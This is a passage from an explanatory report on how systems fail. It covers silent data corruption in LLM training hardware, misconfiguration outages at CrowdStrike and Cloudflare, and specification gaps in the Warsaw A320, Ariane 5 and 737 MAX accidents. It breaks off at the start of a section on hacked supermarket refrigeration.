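In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both. They arranged the calculations so that healthy machines always produced exactly the same results. Any difference within a pair therefore had to come from the faulty hardware.

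Some individual values were wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the effect on a whole training step was small. In the worst case, the error in the gradients was 5.1% of their total size. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss looked almost the same on every machine, but the weights on the faulty machines slowly drifted away from those on the healthy machines. One machine made no errors for 450 steps and then began to drift.

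Drift alone does not make a model worse. The researchers also trained an existing model, Mistral 7B, to answer multiple-choice questions. Models from most of the faulty machines scored about as well as the healthy machine's model, and their answers differed from its answers no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. On one machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on one set of questions. That model got every test question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 91% right. Similar jumps on other machines came earlier, and those models recovered.

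The study could not show how often this happens in a large run, because each model trained on a single machine. The measurements also affected the errors. Comparing results after every small calculation reduced the load on the chips, and one machine that otherwise produced errors at every step rarely produced any.

### Which faults training absorbs

Faulty machines are scarce, and researchers cannot choose what is wrong with them. Tyagi and colleagues instead simulated defects in the circuits of an Nvidia H100, a GPU (the type of chip most used for AI training), and recorded more than 6,000 error patterns. They then reproduced these patterns while training two small GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million weights, in 7,664 runs. Between 57% and 76% of the runs produced a model that predicted text about as well as one trained without faults.

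The damage depends heavily on how often faults occur. Faults in up to 1% of steps made no measurable difference to the final scores, but faults in 5% or more did. Altenbernd and colleagues found a similar pattern when they flipped bits during the training of a 60-million-weight model on one GPU. The final loss was 7.38 with faults in every step, 4.77 with faults in one step out of ten, 4.33 with one in 100, and 4.30 with one in 1,000, the same as with no faults.

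In the same experiments, only flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss. This may help explain why so many runs survive, because real defects seem to flip exponent bits less often than other bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to study faults in a data-centre GPU and found this pattern. About half of all corrupted values became zero, and most of the remaining errors changed several bits at once, so experiments that flip one bit at a time only roughly imitate real defects.

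The two training studies differ on where a fault does the most damage. Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass fairly robust and the backward pass much more sensitive. In the GPT-2 experiments, faults in the forward pass and some in the backward pass did serious damage, but faults in the weight gradients did little. This may be partly because those experiments averaged the weight gradients across 16 GPUs, which diluted one chip's errors. Training on a single GPU involves no such averaging.

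Averaging gradients across chips does not always help. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that if one chip produces a gradient so large that the total becomes infinite, a common safety mechanism shrinks every gradient to zero, and all the machines lose their work for that step. The researchers did not test this on more than one GPU.

Crashes waste time, but engineers notice them. Damage is easier to miss when a run finishes. With FP16, an older 16-bit number format, 16.7% of the smaller GPT-2 model's runs crashed, and another 11.0% finished with a noticeably different score, usually a worse one. With a coarser 8-bit format, 41.9% crashed but only 0.5% finished with a different score. Some GPT-2 models that predicted text normally still did worse on tests of reading and reasoning, so a normal score does not prove that a model is undamaged.

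All these models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and faults were much more frequent in Altenbernd's experiments than companies report. The results are therefore better evidence of which faults are dangerous than of how often faults spoil a commercial model.

### Protection and its costs

The most general defence is to do each calculation more than once. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting an error takes two copies, and correcting it takes three, so that two can outvote the third. Aircraft makers accept the extra computation for critical systems. The A380's landing gear software also kept three copies of critical data, one with every bit flipped, so that it could find and repair a damaged copy. An AI company would find it hard to justify tripling the cost of a training run when most faults do no lasting harm.

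Screening machines for faults takes relatively few resources. The cloud provider in the study by Ma and colleagues puts its machines under heavy load and has them train a small model whose correct results it already knows. But it can run these tests only when no customer is using the machine, and a single training run can last months. Some of the 15 faulty machines passed their first tests and started to fail only after being used for training.

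Programs can also check their results as they run. The simplest check looks for infinity or NaN, which marks an undefined result such as zero divided by zero, but these made up only 1.01% of corrupted values in simulations by Tung and colleagues. A more complex check adds up the rows or columns of a table of numbers before and after a multiplication and compares the totals. Ma and colleagues found that it could not reliably detect the errors on their machines, perhaps because many of the faults were outside the circuits that do the multiplying.

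Altenbernd and colleagues had more success with a program that detects sudden jumps in how much the model's weights change and repeats the training step when one occurs. Injected faults raised the loss of their smallest model from 3.50 to 3.61, but it stayed at 3.50 when the program was running. The monitoring added about 1% to the training time, whereas each undetected fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. But the researchers switched the fault off before repeating a step, and a permanently defective chip might produce the same error again.

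Ma and colleagues propose keeping a spare group of machines that repeats the work of a different group at each step. In a run with 100 groups, this would add about 1% to the hardware and check each group roughly once every 100 steps. These checks would soon detect a machine that made errors constantly, but would probably miss one that made an error once a week.

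## Misconfiguration

A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, permission or data file that changes how otherwise unchanged code behaves. It can make a program do harm even if the program has no bugs and runs on working hardware. Settings determine, for example, how much memory a database may use, who may open a folder, and which AI model answers a customer's question. The imaginary pump's drug library is an example of misconfiguration, because it listed a drug in milligrams by mistake while the pump's program was unchanged.

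Researchers disagree about whether a bug that appears under valid settings counts as a misconfiguration. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) excludes such bugs. *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (Ranković, Šiljić and colleagues, 2024) uses a classification by Facebook engineers that includes them. The classification has three kinds of error that a settings change can introduce: common mistakes such as typos, subtle mistakes that might slow a system down, and valid changes that expose a bug in the software.

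### Why settings are riskier than they look

Changing a setting can have the same effect as changing a program. For example, switching off an infusion pump's dose limit is as dangerous as deleting the code that checks it. But many organizations that test and release code carefully let changes to settings take effect at once.

Cloudflare, which carries roughly 20% of the world's web traffic, described this difference in *Code Orange* (2025) after two outages. New versions of its software went through a staged release, handling only employees' traffic at first and then traffic from a growing share of customers, starting with those on the free plan. The company could reverse the release automatically if anything looked wrong. New settings skipped these stages and reached 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds.

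Cloudflare delivered changes almost instantly because customers under attack want new blocking rules to work immediately, and because it constantly updates its own defences as attackers change their methods. But the company concluded that this speed, though often useful, was rarely necessary.

### The CrowdStrike crash

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor almost everything but a mistake can crash the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers. According to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026), Delta Air Lines cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024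 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* puts the cost to all the affected companies at an estimated $5.4 billion.

The update was a data file containing patterns of suspicious behaviour. Falcon compares what is happening on a computer with these patterns, so CrowdStrike can teach it to recognize a new attack without changing the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explain how one of these files caused the crash:

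1. In February 2024, a new version of Falcon added a type of pattern for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 fields that such a pattern could examine, but the code supplied values for only 20.
2. In tests, every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never had to look at the missing one. All 12 automated test cases had this gap.
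3. In March and April, CrowdStrike sent customers four patterns of the new type. These also had a wildcard in the 21st field, and they worked.
4. On July 19, the company prepared two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A checking program compared them with the definitions file, which wrongly promised 21 values, and passed them both.
5. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released the file to its customers' Windows machines without trying it on a small group first.
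6. The next time Windows reported activity of the relevant kind, Falcon tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. It had no bounds check, a test that an item lies within the list before the program reads it. It therefore took whatever came next in memory as the address of the value. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. The others had already crashed, and many needed someone to reset them or remove the update. By July 29, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were connected again.

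### Was it a bug or a misconfiguration?

The CrowdStrike crashes came from an error in the code, which supplied a list with too few values and did not check its length. The file with the new pattern was configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver", as CrowdStrike says, and the program on the crashed machines had not changed that day. But a misconfiguration also requires a wrong setting, and the new pattern followed the written rules because it used a field that the definitions file offered.

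The crash is therefore best described as the result of a latent bug triggered by a change of settings. Liu and colleagues would exclude it from their study for that reason, while the Facebook classification would count the change as a valid one that exposed a bug. A judge in Georgia used the phrase "programming error" when allowing Delta to sue CrowdStrike, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*. The judge was summarizing Delta's allegations, not ruling on the cause.

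CrowdStrike sent new versions of the program to its own staff first, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Because it treated pattern files as data, it released them to everyone at once, and customers could not delay them. If it had sent the faulty file to its own Windows machines first, they would probably have crashed within minutes, and the company would have lost only a morning's work.

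To address the bug, CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of values, added the bounds check and started testing each field without a wildcard. It also releases pattern files in stages and lets customers decide when to install them, which would limit the damage from a different bug.

### Cloudflare's outages

Cloudflare's network stands between websites and their visitors, and one of its services uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The model relies on a file that lists the traits, called features, it should consider. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and, in 2025, sent it to every machine on its network at once.

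On November 18, 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. The change let users see details of some underlying tables they could already access (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that built the file requested a table's columns without specifying the database. It had previously returned one set of columns, but after the change it also returned the duplicates in the underlying tables.

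The file normally listed about 60 features, but the new one exceeded the software's limit of 200. The newer version of Cloudflare's software stopped with an error, and visitors to many websites saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots could turn away real people.

The cause was hard to recognize because the engineers were updating the database gradually. Every five minutes, the query ran on either an updated part of the database, which produced a bad file, or a part not yet updated, which produced a good one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked more like an attack than an internal fault. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down at the same time. Engineers stopped the bad files about three hours after the trouble began, and all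 services were working again by 17:06 UTC.

The database change was rolled out in stages but the file it affected was not, and the staging made the fault harder to diagnose. As with CrowdStrike, the classification is debatable. Cloudflare attributes the outage in one summary to a bug in the logic that generated the file, but in its plan for preventing another outage it describes the cause as a wrong configuration. The new permission was correct, but it exposed a query's dependence on the old one.

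On December 5, a change to a security tool cut off 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. The company had rushed out the change to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. It then prioritised a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" over all other work. The programme's main aim was to release changes to settings in stages, as Cloudflare already did with software.

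The next large outage came from that programme. Some customers bring their own ranges of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to other networks so that traffic can reach them. Engineers had been removing ranges by hand when customers asked, and the programme aimed to automate risky manual work like this.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how a new automatic task requested the ranges awaiting deletion from another program, but sent the label "pending_delete" with no value after it. The other program applied the filter only when the label had a value, so it returned every range, and the task began deleting them all. As with the imaginary pump that read a blank unit as milligrams, someone left out a value and the program used a dangerous default instead of stopping to request one.

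An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 ranges, a quarter of those that customers had brought, and services that used them had become unreachable. About 800 were back within two hours of the task being stopped. The other 300 or so took longer because the task had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as six hours and seven minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is an hour less.

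Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a range, but not a task that acted without a customer's request. Cloudflare acknowledges that safer releases for the address system were still under development. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the failure. Automation removed the risk of manual error, but also a chance for an engineer to question why the list was so long.

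### What staged release can and cannot prevent

On May 1, 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it had completed the programme. A new tool, Snapstone, packages each change of settings, sends it out gradually and reverses it automatically if the network's health worsens. Most of Cloudflare's internal changes no longer reach the whole network instantly. A server that receives a file it cannot read now keeps using the last good file. If there isn't one, it lets traffic through without the affected feature.

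Cloudflare believes November's bad file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible because the failure was immediate and easy to detect.

Testing a new setting on a small group of machines first is less likely to catch rare faults. Suppose a company has a million machines and sends each new setting to 1,000 of them first. If the setting crashes every machine, the company loses 1,000 instead of a million. But if it crashes only the ten machines with a particular combination of hardware and software, the chance that the first group includes any of them is only about 1%. A larger first group would improve the odds, but it would also expose more customers to the faults that affect every machine.

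Some faults also take longer to appear than any company is likely to wait. The bug behind Microsoft's worldwide email outage in November 2026 had been deployed everywhere for more than three months without causing trouble, as Spiker reported in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (2026). CrowdStrike's first four patterns worked, so they would also have passed a staged release, and the mismatch would have remained on customers' machines.

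Cloudflare has continued to have faulty settings since the programme ended. According to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026), a problem with how the company bundled security certificates stopped some visitors from connecting to some websites in early June. Engineers fixed it on June 3, but the same kind of problem returned two days later. It isn't clear whether those settings had gone through Snapstone, so the outage is weak evidence about staged release. It does show that fixing one faulty setting may leave others in place.

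### Wrong settings that nobody notices

A staged release can stop a bad change only if something measurable gets worse. A permission that lets in too many people may produce no errors, because the system still works for everyone who is supposed to use it. According to Liu and colleagues, a misconfigured Microsoft cloud email server left the data of 20,600 accounts exposed without password protection in February 2023. A server in that state can keep delivering email normally, so a monitor that counts crashes and failed requests would not detect the problem.

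Liu and colleagues also describe a user who misspelled the name of a setting in Jenkins, a program for building and testing software. The setting was supposed to indicate that visitors were using an encrypted connection. Because of the misspelling, Jenkins switched to an unencrypted connection and kept working. To find such faults, someone has to try actions the system should block, such as opening a mailbox without a password.

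### How common misconfiguration is

Figures from large companies suggest that misconfiguration causes a substantial minority of serious incidents. Ranković and colleagues quote earlier research in which it contributed to 16% of production incidents at Facebook, including the company's worst outage until then, in March 2019. At one of Google's main services, it was the second largest cause of disruption. Facebook's share is higher than it would be under the narrower definition, because its classification also counts valid changes that expose bugs.

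Liu and colleagues studied the kinds of configuration mistakes people make. They searched 168,054 questions and reports about widely used software, such as the database MySQL and the web servers Apache and Nginx, and found 772 problems that users had solved by changing their settings.

| Type of misconfiguration | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program cannot get something it needs | 272 (35%) | Apache tries to connect to another program at the wrong port number |
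| The user misunderstands what a setting does | 259 (34%) | A user raises the upload limit in PHP, but Nginx imposes a lower one |
| The setting breaks a rule of the software | 171 (22%) | A user types a semicolon after an amount of memory |
| Components are missing or do not fit together | 100 (13%) | Nginx needs a newer encryption library than the operating system provides |

The counts add up to 802, so some cases presumably belong to more than one type. In 178 of the 272 cases where the program could not get something it needed, the settings pointed it to something that wasn't there, such as a file that was in a different folder.

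This sample is weak evidence of how often misconfiguration does harm, because it contains only problems that someone noticed, asked about in public and solved. It leaves out exposed mailboxes that nobody has discovered and outages that large companies investigate internally. Even so, 112 of the 259 misunderstandings were silent, meaning that the software did something other than what the user wanted without crashing or giving a useful message.

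### Who is to blame

One view is that misconfiguration is mostly the fault of careless operators. Liu and colleagues attribute 37 of the 54 syntax errors in their sample to careless mistakes, such as a missing bracket. Operators also have information that the software lacks. A memory limit may be valid but too low for the data a company wants to load, and no program can reject it without information about the company's plans.

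But those 37 errors are less than 5% of all the cases, and many of the others suggest that the software's design was at fault. One MySQL user tried to turn off network connections by disabling the port and address settings, which seems reasonable. But MySQL went back to its default values, because a different setting, "skip-networking", turns off the network. Of the 58 cases in which components were incompatible, 33 followed a software upgrade and 17 came from a wrong default, so in those cases the user may not have typed anything wrong.

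The same mistake can also have different consequences in different programs. If a user enters certain settings twice, Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, stops with an error, whereas Nginx may ignore one of them without a warning, so the user doesn't find out. This resembles the FDA's conclusion that an infusion pump's poor design can itself cause users to make mistakes.

Designers can prevent some mistakes with automatic checks. Ranković and colleagues built a system that compares new settings with a schema, a written description of the permitted names, types and ranges, and rejects any that do not fit. The system also keeps every earlier version of the settings, so engineers can see what changed before a failure. Facebook adds human review, trials on a few servers and a staged release. A schema would catch a dose entered as a word, but not a permitted dose that is wrong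 for the patient. The schema itself can also be wrong, as CrowdStrike's definitions file was.

When a supplier changes the settings on a customer's machines, the two may blame each other. Delta accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence for releasing the file without a staged rollout. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta also accuses CrowdStrike of installing the file even though Delta had opted out of automatic updates. In May 2025 the judge allowed both claims to proceed. CrowdStrike has sued Delta in turn, and in June 2026 the courts were still deciding who was to blame.

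CrowdStrike's own review suggests how Delta could have refused automatic updates and still received the file, since customers could only refuse updates to the program itself. However, United Airlines cancelled only about 1,500 flights, and most airlines were back to normal within a few days. Delta's own systems may therefore explain part of its losses, but not why its computers crashed.

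## Gaps in the specification

A specification gap is a difference between what is written in the specification and what people needed from the system, as with the imaginary pump that treated a blank unit as milligrams.

Sometimes the specification doesn't cover what the pump should do in a particular case, such as when a nurse changes the bag halfway through a dose. It can also rely on a false assumption, for example that every bag holds 100 micrograms of the drug per millilitre when the hospital has started buying a stronger solution.

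A specification can also use a measure that is a poor substitute for the real goal. An infusion pump can't sense how much of a drug has entered the patient, so it might count the turns of its motor instead. If the tube has slipped out of the patient's arm, the motor keeps turning and the pump records a full dose. Developers who train AI systems to maximize a numerical reward face the same problem.

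### Verification and validation

*Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*, a review of accidents between 1960 and 2019, distinguishes verification, which means checking that a product meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that it can do its job where people will use it.

A tester might leave the unit blank 10,000 times on the imaginary pump and pass the program every time, because it defaults to milligrams as specified. To find the gap, someone would have to question that rule, perhaps after watching nurses use the pump on a busy ward.

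Validation is harder than verification because nobody has written down everything patients and staff need. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is a kind of verification, so it cannot show that the specification is wrong.

### Warsaw, 1993

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died, and 51 of the other 68 people on board were seriously hurt. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) is the official account.

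An A320 slows down after landing using wheel brakes, thrust reversers that direct the engines' thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that rise to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers and reversers can be disastrous if they deploy fully in the air, so the software allowed them only on the ground. It could not detect directly whether the aircraft had landed, so it inferred this from measurements of the two main landing gear legs and their wheels.

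| Device | What the software required |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both legs compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both legs turning at more than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both legs compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both legs turning fast enough |

Other pilots had reported sudden changes in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also tilted the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. But the wind had shifted to a tailwind, which further increased the aircraft's ground speed.

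The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the crew thought they had landed. But the wings were still producing enough lift to keep the aircraft's weight off its legs, and the left leg did not compress for another nine seconds. The wheels were probably also sliding on a film of water, which would have kept them from turning fast enough. The spoilers would have cut the lift, but the software would not raise them until the lift had fallen, and the pilots could not override it.

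By the time the left leg compressed, the aircraft had travelled another 755 metres and had only 1,275 metres of runway remaining. The spoilers and reversers then deployed, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. The commission estimated that it needed about 310 metres more to stop. That is less than half the distance it covered during the nine-second delay, so earlier braking might well have prevented the accident.

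The commission found that the aircraft was in working order. Compressed landing gear legs and spinning wheels are normally good evidence that an aircraft has landed, but they were a poor way to detect a fast, light touchdown on a wet runway.

The commission nevertheless gave the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was well above the permitted 10 knots, the cockpit instruments displayed it, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The commission said the design of the braking systems and a gap in the manual had also affected what the crew could do. The manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots to their speed in such winds, but its tables did not show how much more runway they would then need.

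It also recommended that Airbus look into letting pilots use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even if the software's conditions were not met. An override might have helped at Warsaw, but it would also let a pilot deploy them by mistake in the air. Any rule for recognizing a landing has to balance the danger of blocking them on the ground against the danger of allowing them in flight.

### Ariane 5, 1996

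The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. It carried two identical units, one active and one in reserve, that measured its position and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, an older and slower-accelerating rocket. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces what happened:

1. Before launch, a routine in each unit works out which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.
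2. The routine calculates a number that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew much larger.
3. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the program tried to convert this number to a 16-bit format that can hold nothing above 32,767. The number was too big, which caused a software error.
4. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The reserve unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
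5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
6. The rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air tore it apart.

The routine that caused all this had no purpose after lift-off.

### Bug, specification gap or management failure?

The *SIAM News* headline "Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error" treats the accident as a programming mistake, and there is a good case for this. Engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large to convert. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, to keep the computer's load within 80% of its capacity. A few more lines of code would probably have saved the rocket.

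The engineers chose those three because they believed the values either had a physical limit or would stay far below the maximum. According to Easterbrook (2005), the analysis for Ariane 4 had found that the overflow was not physically possible. This was correct for Ariane 4, and the software never failed in this way on its flights, but the code became dangerous when it flew on a different rocket.

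The inquiry board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors" in the software. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the units. The supplier therefore had no written requirement that the software work at Ariane 5's speeds, and nobody tested whether it did. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem.

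The board also criticized the rule that shut down the processors. Its designers had assumed that an error would come from a random hardware failure, in which case a healthy backup unit could take over. They had not allowed for a software error that would affect both units. The board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it".

The strongest rival explanation is that management failed. Leveson, comparing spacecraft accidents, argues that investigators should look beyond the technical cause to the reasons people made the design errors, such as poor communication and flawed decisions. Several of the board's findings support this. Partners at several contractual levels helped decide which variables to protect. In 1992 the project abandoned a plan to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight. Reviewers did not notice that the tests were inadequate,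 and the board called for clearer authority and responsibility among the partners. On this view, an organization that corrected the code and the specification but kept working the same way would eventually produce another gap.

That is probably true, but it explains how the fault arose and why it survived, not what kind of fault it was. "Specification gap" fits best, because a careful programmer who had only the written requirements would have had no reason to expect such a large number. The shutdown rule was a second gap, and the board considered it the one that finally doomed the flight. The unprotected conversion can also be called a bug, since the board described it as a design error in the software. But if engineers had fixed only that line, the shutdown rule would have remained, and some other software error could still have caused the loss of both units.

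### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On each flight, a software function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up further when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal tail. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that a high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle sensors could activate MCAS when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement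 with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS or a related automatic command pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. On the Ethiopian flight, the two sensors differed by about 59 degrees.

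Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It rated this hazard "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem and follow the procedure for a runaway tail stabilizer. Guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says that the guidance set an expected response time of three seconds or less, and that the Lion Air pilots took longer.

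Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the tail directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the false reading also triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for this.

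On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, switched off the electric controls for the tail and landed safely. That is some evidence that Boeing's assumption was reasonable, but the captain had at one point switched the controls back on, and the problem returned. The Ethiopian crew flew four months after the FAA had told airlines about the hazard and the procedure. They apparently switched off the same controls, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold it level. Flight data suggest that the controls were on again shortly before MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

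The false assumption about pilots was one of several causes. Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). World of Aviation's list of contributing factors includes a sensor that a repairer had miscalibrated, manuals that gave no guidance on MCAS, and a sensor-disagreement alert that did not work. These other faults could do so much damage only because the design let one bad sensor move the tail repeatedly and relied on the pilots to stop it.

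### Requirements in spacecraft software

Accidents are a poor guide to how often specifications are at fault, because investigators study only the few faults that caused a disaster. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined errors that engineers found while testing the software of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz classified 87 errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's as safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

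In about half of these errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it wrongly. Others included wrong limits and missing operations, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. Lutz looked for the human mistake behind each error, and for the weakness in the development process behind that mistake. Although the errors look like ordinary bugs, their main source was a failure to recognize or understand the requirements. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind, a requirement was missing. When software interacted wrongly with other parts of the spacecraft, the usual reason was poor communication between teams, often between programmers and the engineers responsible for the whole system.

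Errors unrelated to safety came more often from the design stage. Lutz's study is therefore good evidence that requirements deserve particular attention in software that can cause serious harm. But it doesn't show that most safety-related errors are specification gaps, because a programmer can also misunderstand a requirement that is complete and correct.

The classification also depends on judgement. NASA training slides (2022) note that many errors can be described as missing requirements. The CrowdStrike crash, for instance, came from code that did not check the length of a list, but one could equally blame a missing requirement to check it. Two researchers could sort the same errors differently and report quite different shares for each category.

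### Can better requirements work close the gap?

Many engineers would reply that these failures call for more careful requirements. Each of the three accidents involved something people could have known beforehand. Ariane 5's engineers had its planned trajectory, Boeing could have simulated a faulty sensor, and wet runways are common. Lutz recommended identifying hazards early, using mathematical notation alongside ordinary language, encouraging teams to talk to one another, and requiring software to handle invalid data. NASA now requires its projects to use certain methods for analysing requirements and suggests many more.

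This work prevents accidents, but there is evidence that it misses some gaps. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, studied problem reports from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had long experience of building spacecraft. During testing of two Mars rovers, 218 reports led to changes in the flight software, and 46 of these involved missing or incomplete requirements. On seven spacecraft already in flight, 11 of 44 critical problems also involved such requirements.

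Four of those 11 cases arose because hardware had failed or deteriorated. The other seven involved unusual events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft and made it hard to work out its position. Engineers dealt with all 11 by sending new software. Experienced teams were therefore still discovering requirements after launch. Better methods may have reduced the number of gaps, but there is no comparable group of spacecraft built without those methods to test this.

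Some teams respond to a newly discovered requirement by giving the operators a new procedure. This avoids the risk of changing complicated software, but Lutz and Mikulski think it is overly optimistic to rely on operators when a mistake would have severe consequences. Some of the problems in flight occurred because people did not follow existing procedures.

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could do harm. Engineers can take each component and work out what would happen if it failed, or start with a disaster and work backwards to its possible causes. This is a good way to find dangerous failures of known parts and functions, including combinations of failures that no single team would notice.

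People can identify a hazard and still underrate it because of a false assumption, as happened with both Ariane and Boeing. Ariane's engineers had put the variable that caused the failure on their list of seven, and Boeing had listed unwanted MCAS activation as a hazard. Hazard analysis would have worked better if someone had tested the assumptions as thoroughly as the equipment.

### Why no list can be shown to be complete

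A list of conditions can be complete for a small, closed system. If a machine's behaviour depends only on whether each of three doors is open or closed, there are eight combinations, and an engineer can write a rule for each. With 20 doors there are 1,048,576 combinations, but a computer can still check them all.

That check covers only the conditions on the list, so it cannot reveal that the machine also behaves differently when the room floods. To prove the list complete, the engineer would have to compare it with a full description of everything that could affect the machine. Such a description might be possible in a sealed laboratory. But an aircraft is exposed to weather, worn parts and tired people, and any description of what could affect it could also have omissions. Lutz cites earlier work by Leveson that identified common false assumptions about control software, including the assumption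 that engineers can anticipate every circumstance and specify the right behaviour for it.

Long experience makes a serious omission from the specification less likely, but only while conditions stay the same. Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence that its software worked on Ariane 4, but weak evidence that it would work on a rocket with a different trajectory.

Designers can cover cases they didn't foresee with a general rule, such as "in any other case, stop", but this helps only if stopping is safe. Ariane 5's specification had such a rule for software errors, and following it destroyed the rocket. A general rule also works only if the system can recognize that something unusual is happening. The A320's braking logic specified what to do for every combination of leg and wheel measurements, so a rule for "any other case" would not have applied at Warsaw, where the logic kept the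 spoilers down.

Designers can instead limit what a system can do when its information is wrong, whatever the reason. The Ariane inquiry recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error. Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, pushes the nose down only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. The first change would not help if both sensors were wrong in the same way, perhaps because of ice, but the other two still might.

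## Hacking and other security compromise

On November 2, 2026, supermarkets in at least six European countries reported that intruders had taken over their refrigeration systems. The intruders set one Swedish supermarket's fridges and freezers to 50°C, and a unit at a butcher's shop in Athens to 150°C. According to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), the attacks spoiled tons of food and cost millions of dollars.

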